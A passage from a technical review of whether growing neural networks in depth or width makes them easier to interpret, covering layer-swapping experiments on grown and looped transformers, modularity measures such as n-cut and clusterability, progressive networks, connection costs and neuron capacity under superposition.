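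### Swapping and reversing layers

If a grown model consists of similar blocks, swapping them should do little harm. Kapl and colleagues swapped groups of one, two, four or eight consecutive layers in the trained models. Swapping single layers made little difference to any model, except near the input. With larger groups, the baseline's accuracy soon collapsed, but the grown models lost relatively little accuracy with groups of up to four. When they swapped groups of eight in the middle, only the grown models still performed better than chance on a variable-assignment task.

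Some of this tolerance arises because the grown models contain copies of the same layers. Swapping two neighbouring groups of four puts every layer where another copy of the same original layer used to be. If the copies had never diverged, the swap would change nothing, whatever the blocks computed. Swapping groups of two, however, breaks the ABCD order, so the grown models' tolerance of those swaps is more informative.

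In the grown models, blocks could be swapped, but the order of layers within a block mattered. Reversing four consecutive layers did far more damage to these models than swapping the same number, and the damage was worst when the reversal covered the last two layers of one block and the first two of the next. The baseline was fairly robust to reversals among its later layers, which fits the idea that those layers make small, largely independent refinements.

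### A cycle of four

The layers within a block also behaved differently from one another. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens. Kapl and colleagues divided the length of each attention output by the length of the residual stream. In the middle of the grown models, this ratio was lowest at the first layer of each block and rose to a peak at the last.

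The direction of the output followed a similar cycle, most clearly in MIDAS. At the start of a block, the attention output was nearly perpendicular to the stream or pointed slightly against it, so it was adding something new or weakening something already there. By the end of the block, it pointed slightly along the stream. The direction varied less in the baseline.

Skipping layers suggested that layers have more specific roles within a block. Apart from the earliest layers, the second layer of a block caused the most disruption when skipped, often in the layer immediately after it. To find direct dependencies between layers, Kapl and colleagues then subtracted one earlier layer's output from the input to a single later layer and changed nothing else. Removing almost any earlier layer's output affected the third layer of each middle block. They think this third layer may gather information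 that earlier layers have prepared.

These results describe the largest changes found over all the examples and token positions, so a layer that depends heavily on its predecessors in one unusual sentence could look the same as one that always does. The roles are therefore hypotheses about what the layers do, and the experiments don't identify the information that the third layer gathers.

The length of the cycle depended on the growth step. The researchers also grew 1.7B models three layers at a time and 360M models eight at a time. The 1.7B models had peaks at the end of every third layer, and in the 360M models the attention output was most aligned with the stream at the end of every eighth. The cycle is therefore not specific to steps of four layers. But a model that grows by eight layers also copies eight layers, so these results can't show whether the growing or the copying causes the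 cycle.

### What similar weights show

Kapl and colleagues treated each block's feedforward weights as a single vector and measured the cosine similarity between blocks. In the baseline, the similarity was close to zero for every pair. The grown models had clearly similar blocks, in a pattern that followed the growth rule. The similarities were symmetric around the middle of the network with LIDAS but were skewed towards the earlier blocks with MIDAS, as expected, since MIDAS takes the earlier block when there are two in the middle.

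This comparison exaggerates the difference between grown and ordinary models because it depends on the order in which a layer lists its neurons. For example, two layers could have the same two hidden neurons, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), but list them in opposite orders. If their outgoing weights are rearranged to match, the layers compute the same function, yet the cosine similarity between their incoming weights, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), is zero. Copied layers start with their neurons in the same order, while layers with separate random starting weights have no common order. The baseline's blocks could therefore do similar work without this measure detecting it. Matching similar neurons before comparing the weights would be a fairer test.

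### Models that repeat a block on purpose

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times in a row. It has the repetition of a grown model but runs at full depth from the first training step. Saunshi and colleagues noticed that the weights of stacked models still resembled those of a looped model at the end of training, and conjectured that this resemblance explained the stacked models' reasoning gains. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) supports the connection by reporting a very similar advantage in looped models, but leaves the reason for it open.

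Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared the internals of looped and depth-grown models at the 1.7B size. One looped model ran a single block of four layers six times. The other had four separate layers at each end and ran a four-layer middle block four times, so both had an effective depth of 24. Both resembled LIDAS on all the depth measures. Their residual streams grew more slowly than the baseline's, their attention contributions followed a four-layer cycle, and one layer in every four depended directly on most of the earlier ones.

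Swapping a single pair of layers did much more damage to the fully looped model than to the baseline or LIDAS. The model with separate layers at each end was about as robust as those two. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make a model tolerant of reordering. The researchers suggest that copying in the middle lets a grown model develop its own specialised first and last layers, with a more loosely repeated section between them.

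They then ran one of the four-layer blocks in the middle of each trained model again, without further training. This raised the grown models' accuracy on some primitives, as much as doubling it on a task that involved copying real words. The baseline rarely benefited. One repetition brought most of the gain, two usually gave the best result, and further repetitions often reduced accuracy.

This is a more demanding test than finding a cycle in a graph, because an extra pass could easily have ruined the model's output. It shows that a middle block can usefully process its own output, but not that each pass carries out a step of reasoning, since copying words doesn't require a chain of deductions. When Kapl and colleagues trained the models to use a repeated block during the last 15% of training, the baseline also improved. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 10.61%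 to 12.59%, while LIDAS rose from 13.34% to 17.36%. Growth seems to make a block easier to reuse, but an ordinary model can learn to reuse one too.

### How far copied layers drift apart

An explanation of one block may not fit its copies if they have diverged during training. In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar copied layers remain. They grew a model from four layers to eight and then sixteen by copying layers, and in the last stage the model ran a middle block of four layers twice. At 370 million parameters, the average cosine similarity between the weights of layers copied from the same source in the final growth step fell from 1 to 0.383 by the end of training, compared with 0.024 for other pairs of layers.

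Liang and colleagues also tested function by making one layer do another's work. They gave the substitute the original layer's input, rescaled its output to the original's length and measured how much the model's loss rose:

| Part replaced | Substitute with the same original ancestor | Substitute with a different ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.0288 | 0.0985 |
| Feedforward | 0.0545 | 0.0979 |

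Related layers replaced each other better than unrelated layers did, especially for attention, but they weren't interchangeable. This is stronger evidence than similar weights, because reordering the neurons inside a layer changes its weights but not its output. The result comes from a single training run of a model that loops as well as grows.

The same study compared UpLoop with a second model that trained at its full sixteen layers while UpLoop was growing, then switched to the same looped architecture at the same point. Both models saw the same tokens and had the same architecture for the last 56% of training. UpLoop finished with a lower loss (2.743 against 2.759), despite using less computation. Its two passes through the shared block were also more alike. Replacing the attention output of a layer's second pass with that of its first raised the loss by 0.009 in UpLoop and 0.014 in the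 other model. The early stages left an internal difference that later training didn't remove, although this comparison again can't separate the effect of growth from that of copying.

### The pattern changes with the task

In image models, copying doesn't always lead to the same structure. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) grew vision transformers with two training objectives. One, masked autoencoding, trains the model to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. The other, DINOv3, trains it to match the output of a slowly updated version of itself. In both cases the grown and fixed-depth models had the same final architecture and were trained on the same amount of data.

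In the grown masked autoencoders, attention alternated between the whole image and small regions, in a cycle that matched the four-layer growth steps. This pattern remained after long training at full depth, even as the copied weights became less similar.

In DINOv3, attention instead moved from local to global through the network, and growth made this happen earlier. The training objective may explain the difference, but the main experiments also used different growth rules. The masked autoencoders copied their last block, while the DINOv3 models copied from the middle. According to the published schedules, DINOv3 also spent about 49% of the growth period at full depth, compared with 29% for the masked autoencoders, which gave its layers more time to specialise.

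Growth also affected depth use differently in image models than in language models. In both kinds of grown image model, skipping the earliest layers disturbed later representations more than in the baselines, while skipping many of the later layers disturbed them less. So growing a network in depth doesn't generally make it depend more on its late layers.

Copying from the middle, as MIDAS does, isn't always best either. For the smaller masked autoencoders, copying the last block raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet from 60.28% to 63.64%, while MIDAS lowered it to 59.59%. The three seeds behind each figure apply only to the classifier's training, so they don't show how much retraining the autoencoder would change the results.

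### Deep computation without repeated blocks

Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a network can make good use of its depth without repeated blocks. They trained models of about 400 million parameters from scratch, some shallow and wide, others deep and narrow. With the standard residual stream, loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782 as depth increased from 16 to 32 layers. With a design called HC, which keeps several residual streams and mixes them, loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699. Full AttnRes, a design that lets each layer draw directly on the outputs of all earlier layers, also improved with depth.

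These models used their extra layers more effectively, but their layers remained distinct. A model can therefore use its depth well without having a regular structure, even though the two appear together in MIDAS and LIDAS. A repeating structure might help someone trying to interpret a model, but better use of depth alone would not make the model easier to interpret.

The layers of ordinary models also come to depend on each other more than the early-exit results might suggest. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured what a group of layers produces only when all of them are present. In a simple invented example, the stream starts at 1. The first layer adds 2, and the second adds its input minus 2, or zero if that is negative. The second layer would add nothing by itself, but it adds 1 after the first layer, so that contribution depends entirely on the two layers acting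 together.

Kim and Lim calculated the equivalent quantity for up to six neighbouring layers, relative to the size of the last layer's update. It rose during the training of Pythia-410M, an ordinary language model, from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. In all seven models and for every group size they tested, removing this joint contribution harmed predictions more than removing a random direction of the same length. Layers evidently come to depend on each other even in a network trained at full depth from the start. Applying the same measure to a grown model could show whether its blocks are self-contained, which swapping them can't establish.

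### Is a repeating network easier to explain?

A more regular structure could plausibly make a transformer easier to interpret. If 24 layers contain six versions of the same four operations, someone who understood those four would know a good deal about the rest. The substitution results of Liang and colleagues support a modest version of this idea. They show that corresponding layers can partly replace each other, so an explanation of one layer would at least be a good starting point for explaining the others like it.

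But layers with identical weights can still behave differently. Saunshi and colleagues examined ALBERT, a language model in which every layer has the same weights, and compared which feedforward neurons were most active at each depth. The middle layers resembled one another, while the first and last behaved differently. Because the weights were the same, these differences came from the layers' inputs. To explain a repeated block, an investigator would have to describe both its operation and what that operation achieves on each pass.

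Greater reliance on late layers can make a model harder to interpret. On the variable-assignment task, an investigator could learn most of how the baseline reaches its answer by studying the first 18 layers, but would need to study all 24 for LIDAS. Early predictions, which are commonly used to follow a model's reasoning, are also less informative about the outcome when the predictions change until the end. If the third layer of every block depends on nearly everything before it, tracing its inputs could lead back through most of the network.

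The tests so far concern whole layers or their attention and feedforward parts. Kapl and colleagues write of "distinct computational circuits", but they don't isolate the units and connections behind a particular behaviour in either of their papers, or count features or polysemantic neurons. The repeated blocks could be full of superposition. There would then be fewer kinds of layer to study, but each would be as hard to interpret as before.

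Liang and colleagues come closest to explaining a behaviour. In their 1.3B model, they stopped the tokens of a question from attending to the value of the variable it asked about, and compared this with blocking an unrelated value. During the first pass through the shared block, accuracy was the same whichever value they blocked. During the second, blocking the correct value reduced accuracy by 14.5 percentage points. The model therefore seems to look up the answer on the second pass, though that pass spans four layers and the experiment doesn't narrow the location further. The ordinary model they trained has no second pass, so the experiment can't show that the lookup would be harder to locate there.

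Variable assignment would be a good task for comparing pruned circuits from LIDAS and the baseline. If repetition helps interpretation, an explanation of the circuit in one block should predict how the next block behaves, including the mistakes the model makes when someone changes the assignments. That would save an investigator effort, whereas a high similarity score might not.

### Growth or copying?

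The existing comparisons change both when layers are added and how they are initialized. The baseline starts at full depth with each layer randomly initialized, while the grown models start shallow and fill their extra layers with copies. Several results suggest that copying accounts for much of the regular structure. The looped models have the same four-layer cycle although they never grow. MIDAS and LIDAS add capacity on the same schedule but copy different layers, and their weight similarities differ just as those choices predict.

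Performance also depends on which layers are copied. Saunshi and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters using gradual stacking, which copies the last block, and MIDAS, which copies the middle one. Both methods added layers at the same times and used the same data in the same order. Gradual stacking scored 23.5% on maths problems, the same as the baseline, while MIDAS scored 30.3%. With a slower schedule, the scores were 17.3% and 29.0%. Growing the model in stages was therefore not enough to produce the gain. But both methods copied layers, so the comparison doesn't test growth without copying.

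Two further kinds of model would help to separate the causes. Neither appears in the language-model experiments of Saunshi or Kapl and their colleagues:

| | New or extra layers start as copies | They start with their own random weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Depth grows during training** | MIDAS, LIDAS | Missing control |
| **Full depth from the start** | Missing control | Ordinary baseline |

The first control would grow on the LIDAS schedule and insert layers at the same places, but give the new layers random weights. Each new layer's last weight matrices would be set to zero so that adding it doesn't disturb the model. If the four-layer cycle still appeared, copying couldn't be its cause. If the cycle disappeared but the reasoning gains remained, the gains wouldn't depend on the cycle.

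The second control would start with 24 layers. The first four would have random weights, the other twenty would be copies of them in the same repeating order, and all would then train freely. A cycle at the end of training would show that starting with repeated weights is enough to produce one, without any growth. If no cycle appeared, that might be because the layers were copied before they had learned anything. LIDAS copies layers that already do useful work, which may be more likely to keep their roles.

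*From Growing to Looping* reports a small experiment related to the second control. Kapl and colleagues took trained looped models, gave each repetition its own weights, and fine-tuned them on variable assignment. These models started at full depth with identical blocks, which could then diverge, but they did worse than looped models whose blocks stayed identical. Fine-tuning is too short to show what starting with repeated blocks would lead to over a full training run. Still, the result suggests that part of the benefit of looping comes from sharing weights throughout training, which no grown model does.

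There is also some indirect evidence about weight sharing during growth. Liang and colleagues report that Chen and others (2026) grew the repeated core of a model with either shared or separate weights, using equal computation. Both versions improved how performance scaled with computation, and separate weights did better by a constant factor, so strict repetition is evidently not necessary for that benefit. But by Liang and colleagues' general description of grown models, the separate layers still began as duplicates, so the random-weight control is still needed to show what the growth schedule does by itself.

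## Does growth produce separate modules?

Swapping the blocks of a grown transformer does little harm, which shows that the blocks are alike but not that they are separate. Separate modules would help in a different way, because an investigator could study a group of units by itself if it did one job and exchanged little with the rest of the network. But a group that is distinct in how its units are connected doesn't necessarily have its own function.

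### How modular does the wiring have to be?

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network in two halves of 100 recurrent neurons and showed each half a different handwritten digit. The network had to return the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. The halves therefore needed to exchange only one bit of information, whether a digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the fraction *p* of the possible connections between the halves that were present. For this network, the modularity score is

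Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which is 0 when every connection is present and approaches 0.5 as *p* approaches 0.

They used three tests of whether each half specialised in its own digit: they retrained a small readout on each half, searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised a given digit, and measured how much a half's activity changed when only the other half's digit changed. In the first and third tests, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections were present. In the second, it rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the cross-connections present, the halves showed little or no specialisation. We could therefore infer little about what a grown network's parts do from a similar score.

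Other methods define modules by the units' activity instead of their connections. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) applies the same kind of score to the similarity between units, so two units can share a module without a strong connection between them. Modules in activity and in wiring may also develop at different times. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) tracked both in recurrent networks trained to separate their activity into groups. In the half of the runs that succeeded, the activity separated within the first 300 training steps, and the wiring followed more slowly.

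### Clusters in ordinary networks

To claim that growth creates modules, one first needs to know how modular ordinary networks are. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph whose connections have the absolute values of the weights. They score a division into clusters X₁ to Xₖ by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest)/vol(Xᵢ)

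Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total weight attached to its units, with each internal connection counted twice, once at each end. A low n-cut means most of the weight stays inside the clusters.

Suppose units *a* and *c* feed units *b* and *d*. The connections *a–b* and *c–d* have weight 4, and *a–d* and *c–b* have weight 1. If *a* and *b* form one cluster and *c* and *d* the other, the connections between the clusters have a total weight of 2. Each unit's connections have a total weight of 5, so each cluster's volume is 10, and the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Pairing *a* with *d* and *c* with *b* gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leads out of it, which is 20% for the better division.

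Uneven weights produce some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, look for clusters again, and check whether the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions. The four weights in the example can be arranged in six ways. Two of these have a best n-cut of 0.4 and the other four about 1.10, so a third of the arrangements are as clusterable as the original, and the clusters in such a small network could easily be due to chance.

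Larger networks are often more clusterable than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 units, then pruned 90% of the weights. When the networks were divided into ten clusters, all ten of the pruned networks trained on MNIST without dropout had a lower n-cut, meaning they were more clusterable, than every one of 320 shuffles. Unpruned networks of this type were also usually more clusterable than their shuffles, as were all the large ImageNet classifiers they examined. The pattern was weaker in other networks, and pruning small convolutional networks did not make them more clusterable relative to their shuffles.

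The clusters were also far from separate. The average n-cut in the ten-cluster check was 7.14, against 7.40 for the shuffles. This means that about 71% of a typical cluster's weight led to other clusters, compared with 74% in the shuffles. Dropout lowered the 71% to 67%. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), calls the trained networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

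In one experiment, Filan and colleagues tested whether the task affects the wiring. They put two shrunken digits side by side in each image. In one dataset the digits always matched, and in the other they were independent and the network had to add them. Processing the two halves separately is useful for the second task, and the networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to their shuffles. However, their n-cut wasn't lower in absolute terms, and the experiment didn't test whether the clusters corresponded to the two digits.

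Initial weights also affect how clusterable a trained network is. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, weakened the connections between units with different tags to 0.6 of their initial strength, and strengthened the others. After ordinary training, the fully connected networks were more clusterable than usual and just as accurate, though the effect was much weaker in convolutional networks. A growth step that starts the connections between old and new units near zero similarly weakens connections between groups, so any resulting clusters might come from the starting weights rather than from when the units were added.

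### A recurrent network that gains a module at every step

In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) grew networks explicitly out of modules. In their task, N-parity, the network receives a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. After each digit, it must determine whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones. If the latest digits are 1, 1, 0, the answer is yes for N = 2 and no for N = 3. A larger N requires a longer memory.

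Each network began with one module of 5, 10, 15 or 20 recurrent neurons and a readout for N = 2. Once its accuracy exceeded 98% on the current task and averaged more than 98% on the earlier ones, it gained a new module and a readout for the next value of N. The new module started as a copy of the previous one and received the current digit and the previous module's activity. All earlier modules were frozen, so only the new module's weights and the links into it were trainable.

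The comparison networks each had a single block of 20, 54, 91 or 128 interconnected neurons. Hamidi and colleagues also added a readout to these networks for each new task, but no neurons, and they kept retraining all the weights on every task so far. They chose the sizes so that the two kinds of network had similar numbers of trainable parameters at N = 30.

All but the smallest modular networks solved a new task in every epoch and had reached N = 60 when training stopped after 60 epochs. One run continued to N = 200 before the researchers ended it. The single-block networks stopped improving much earlier. Hamidi and colleagues also trained networks of both kinds up to N = 10, then for ten more epochs on a harder task. The modular networks were consistently more accurate.

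When Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the connections, in proportion to the size of the weights, the modular networks tolerated more of it than the single-block networks. But the single-block networks better withstood disturbances to the neurons' time constants, the trainable numbers that set how quickly each neuron's activity fades.

The modular networks were also more sensitive to noise in the links between modules than in the connections inside them. Noise affected modules late in the chain most, because errors accumulated from one module to the next. So each module has its own task but depends on the modules before it to do it.

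Hamidi and colleagues also tested whether the modular network's success depends on copying existing weights into new modules. They started new five-neuron modules with random weights instead. Copying the connections within modules gave a slight advantage, but copying the links between modules gave none, so the network's success doesn't depend on copying. This comparison measured only performance, and the language-model experiments don't include it.

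They also trained networks with part of each new module held fixed. With five-neuron modules, they kept the internal connections learned for N = 2 and trained only the links from the previous module. These networks still reached about N = 15, compared with about 10 for single-block networks. With ten-neuron modules, fixing the internal connections made no difference. When they fixed the links instead, the networks failed from N = 3 onwards.

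### The wiring had already imposed the modules

These results show that a chain of modules suits the task, but they don't show that growth creates modules. The designers decided which neurons belonged together, allowed only one-way links between neighbouring modules, and gave each module a readout for a different task. Any network built and trained this way will have modules in its wiring, each with a nominal function, regardless of what the module learns.

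The wiring also makes the task much easier. The last N digits are the current digit and the N − 1 digits before it, so if the previous module's output was correct one step ago, a new module needs only to combine that output with the current digit using exclusive-or. It receives exactly these two signals, so its problem is no harder at N = 60 than at N = 3. A trained module might not use this shortcut, but if it does, that would explain why fixing the links between modules was so damaging. The single-block network would have to learn some such arrangement by itself.

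The comparison network also had no frozen weights, so learning a new task could interfere with old ones, and it had far fewer neurons. At N = 30, a chain has 29 modules of 15 neurons each, or 435 neurons, while the corresponding single block has 91. Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that counting only trainable parameters ignores the resources that neurons use.

The first control would be to build the whole chain at the start, with the same readouts and sequence of tasks, and train all the modules without freezing any. If this chain did as well as the grown one, the wiring would be enough to explain the advantage. A second control would also start with the whole chain, but train one module at a time and freeze the earlier ones. This would be equivalent to growing the network, provided that each module starts with the same weights when its turn comes, because signals only travel forwards and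 an untrained module can't affect those before it.

A test of whether growth creates modules would have to avoid building them into the wiring. A single block could gain 15 neurons at each step, with connections allowed in both directions between old and new neurons, and every readout able to use all of them. A comparison block would have all its neurons from the start and learn the same sequence of tasks. The experimenter could then check whether neurons added at the same step formed clusters more than chance would predict, and whether silencing one of these groups damaged one task much more than the others. Growing the block both with and without freezing would show whether growth or freezing was responsible.

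### A new column for every task

Progressive neural networks also have modules built in by design, but their inventors examined in detail how the modules use each other. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) wanted a network to learn a series of games without forgetting any. For each game they added a column, a complete small network with random initial weights, and froze all earlier columns. Each layer of the new column receives input from the layer below it and from the corresponding layers of the old columns. No connections run the other way, so old columns behave exactly as before.

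Rusu and colleagues used two methods to find which old features a new column relied on. The first adds noise to one column's activity at a given layer until the game score falls by half. If this takes noise with a variance of 0.5 in the old column and 2 in the new one, the inverses are 2 and 0.5, so the old column gets 80% of the responsibility for that layer and the new column 20%. The second method, which is faster, measures how strongly the network's choice of action responds to very small changes in each feature. It gave similar results.

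The first experiments used altered versions of the video game Pong. When a network that had learned ordinary Pong moved to a mirror-image version, it reused the visual features in the first two layers but had to relearn most of the next layer, because the ball and paddle were in different places. For a zoomed version, it reused the first layer and learned new features in the second. The original network effectively used only one of the eight feature maps in its first layer, which responded to the moving ball and the paddle, and the later columns used the same one. In these experiments, an investigator can tell where a feature is, which task it came from and which other tasks use it.

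Three-column networks trained on Atari games did best when they combined old and new features, and worst when they depended entirely on old visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that ready-made features may lead quickly to a mediocre solution. As more columns were added, the new ones also contributed less and used a smaller share of their own features, so much of the added capacity was unnecessary.

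Rusu and colleagues controlled for the architecture with a two-column baseline whose frozen first column had random weights instead of trained ones. On a scale where a single new network scores 100, the network with the random column averaged 134 on the Pong variants and the one with the trained column averaged 209. On the Atari games, the scores were 96 and 132. The layout and the freezing were the same, so the difference comes from what the first column had learned. However, each score averages only the best three of 25 runs, and they didn't compare the grown network with one of the same size that learned all the games together.

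Their analysis also shows that a column isn't a self-contained module. The network for mirror-image Pong consists of new upper layers on top of old visual features, so explaining it means reading both columns. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) limits how widely a skill is spread across columns by putting an adjustable gate on each link to an earlier column. The gates can block columns that don't help a new skill, and they are used to calculate what fraction of the new skill's output comes from each earlier skill. These fractions indicate which columns to study, but not what information those columns supply.

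### Making connections expensive

Modules can also emerge in networks that never grow, if something in training favours them. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed this with simulated evolution. The networks received eight pixels and had to report whether there was an object on both the left and the right. In one group, selection favoured performance alone. In the other, it also favoured short connections, but only a quarter of the time.

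After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost had a median modularity score (Q) of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of runs with the cost and in none without it. In 39% of runs with the cost, individual units correctly answered the left and right questions separately. The networks with a connection cost also performed slightly better. When the task changed to finding an object on either side, they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

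Clune and colleagues also searched for good networks at every level of modularity and found many high-performing ones that weren't modular at all. Selecting for performance alone therefore didn't favour modules. Growth has the same problem, because adding units in stages doesn't by itself penalise connections between old and new units.

The connection cost also raised Q on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels. This task had no separate subproblems for modules to solve, so the higher Q reflected only a lower connection cost. Q rose less than on the divisible task, but someone who looked only at Q could still mistake the increase for a division of labour.

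### Modules that a person can see

Brain-inspired modular training adapts the idea to gradient descent. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) assigns every neuron a position on a plane and adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of each connection's weight size times its length. At regular intervals, training also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer when this shortens the connections. Swapping doesn't change what the network computes, but it can bring together neurons that gradient descent would have left far apart.

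In one test, a network had to calculate two formulas, each using a different pair of its four inputs. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula, visible in a drawing of the weights. Performance worsened by different amounts across tests. The loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 in this test and roughly tenfold in another, while accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Parts of a network can be separate in its wiring without having separate functions. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 (taking the remainder after division by 59) formed three clearly separate branches, but removing any one of them reduced its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to voting, with all three branches contributing to the same answer. Someone who studied only one branch couldn't have predicted the network's answers.

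Soligo and colleagues found that the task can also limit separation. In two of their grid worlds, a strong penalty on connections produced completely independent modules for movement along different axes, but moderately reduced success. In the third, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. Both modules kept using the key's identity however strong the penalty was, because neither could choose a direction without it.

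Penalties on activity can also encourage modularity. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) derives such a penalty from the noise in biological neurons and reports that it reduces overall activation and pushes networks towards modular solutions.

### Training for clusters directly

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, make the clusters themselves part of the training objective. They divide the units of a layer into equal groups in advance and measure clusterability as

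C = (sum of squared weights inside groups)/(sum of all squared weights)

In the earlier four-unit example, the weights inside the groups were 4 and 4 and the weights between them were 1 and 1, so C is 32/34, or about 0.94. Training minimises the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets how strongly clustering is rewarded. Without this term, an image classifier divided into two clusters had a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

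Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off to test what each one did. On CIFAR-10, one of the four clusters could identify deer when the others were off, and the network failed to recognise deer without it. This is better evidence of a functional module than any score based on weights.

They then pruned the networks to find the smallest circuit for each class. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits were on average 61.25% larger than the clustered network's, and the difference ranged from 33% to 90% across the ten classes. On MNIST, the difference averaged about 38% and ranged from 8% to 68%.

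Smaller circuits may result from sparsity rather than modularity. Completely separating a layer into four equal clusters removes three quarters of its connections, and Gao and colleagues obtained smaller circuits in transformers from sparsity alone. A useful control would be a network with just as many weights near zero, but scattered across the layer. If its circuits were equally small, that would suggest that the division into clusters had not contributed to the reduction.

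The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small fine-tuned with the clusterability term, at least one cluster could predict correctly by itself for about 99% of the samples, compared with about 70% in the ordinary model. But several clusters may each have been sufficient for the same sample, which would mean that they duplicated one another.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) say that enforcing clusterability reduces accuracy and doesn't give the clusters meaningful roles. Their alternative leaves the weights unconstrained. For each image, only the module with the strongest activity passes on its output, and an extra loss term encourages confident choices of module while keeping all the modules in use. On ImageNet-100, related classes used the same module about three times as often as chance would predict,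 and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the modules active during training, the modules still came to prefer certain classes, but they also came to rely on each other, so they didn't work well alone. The same could happen in a grown network whose old and new units continue to train together, leaving new units that specialise but can't be understood separately.

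### What growth would have to add

A full-size network can develop modules if it is trained with a connection cost, a clusterability term or competition between groups of units. Growing a network for this purpose would be justified only if it produced better modules than these methods do at the same accuracy and final size. The grown network's modules would have to do better in tests that switch them on and off, or make the network's behaviour on new inputs easier to predict. A higher Q or C wouldn't be enough, because the direct methods can raise those scores as far as the loss allows.

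Growing a network in stages does provide a record of when each part was added. In a progressive network, the investigator knows from the start which column was trained on which game, whereas someone who finds groups with a clustering algorithm still has to work out what they do. This advantage depends on the tasks arriving separately, and growth isn't the only way to get it. Gradient routing, as Rossigneux and Haroun describe it, controls which parts of a network learn from which data, and could assign each game to a different part of a full-size network.

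Growth and direct pressure, such as a penalty on connections, could also work together. An experimenter could test this by training grown networks and networks that start at full size, each with and without the penalty. All the networks would have the same final size, and the full-size ones would start with the same weak links between groups that the growth steps create. If only the grown networks with the penalty developed groups that worked independently, the timing of growth would have contributed something that the penalty and the initial weights could not.

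## Does adding neurons later reduce the sharing of neurons between features?

A network can have clearly separated modules and still be hard to interpret if the neurons inside each module respond to several unrelated features. A shortage of neurons is one cause of this sharing, and a growing network has the fewest neurons when it learns its first features. Adding more later might let those features spread out, or they might stay in the neurons that first learned them. In the experiment closest to testing this, splitting neurons reduced the overlap between features, but accuracy was highest when the split came early.

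### Why narrow networks share neurons

If two features each appear independently in 4% of a network's inputs, they appear together in only 0.16%, so a neuron that responds to both rarely has to handle them at once. Sharing the neuron then does little harm and leaves other neurons free. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows that neurons in very small networks go from responding to one feature to responding to several as features become rarer. In one case with ten features, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons when features appeared in at most 4% of inputs.

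*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a trade-off in how a network divides up a limited number of dimensions. If **w**ᵢ is the list of weights that connect feature *i* to each neuron, the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (**w**ᵢ·**w**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ·**w**ⱼ)²

The numerator is the feature's squared overlap with itself. The denominator sums its squared overlaps with all features, including *i*, so capacity is 1 when no other feature overlaps with this one and falls as the overlaps increase. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart. Each pair then has a dot product of −½, so each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the total is 2. The total cannot exceed the number of neurons, so adding neurons raises the limit.

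High capacity doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents only one feature. Suppose one feature has weights (1, 1) on two neurons and another has (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so both have a capacity of 1, yet each neuron receives input from both features. Capacity measures how much features overlap with one another, so every neuron could still be polysemantic even when capacity is high.

### Copying a shared neuron, or dividing its inputs

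Suppose a small network has one neuron with weights (1, 1) on features *a* and *b*, so each feature has a capacity of ½. If a growth step copies the neuron, each feature still has a capacity of ½, although two neurons could give each a capacity of 1. Further training can't raise both capacities to 1 until something makes the copies differ.

Dividing the inputs between the two neurons instead gives one neuron weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Each feature then has a capacity of 1, and the number of nonzero weights stays at two, whereas copying raised it to four.

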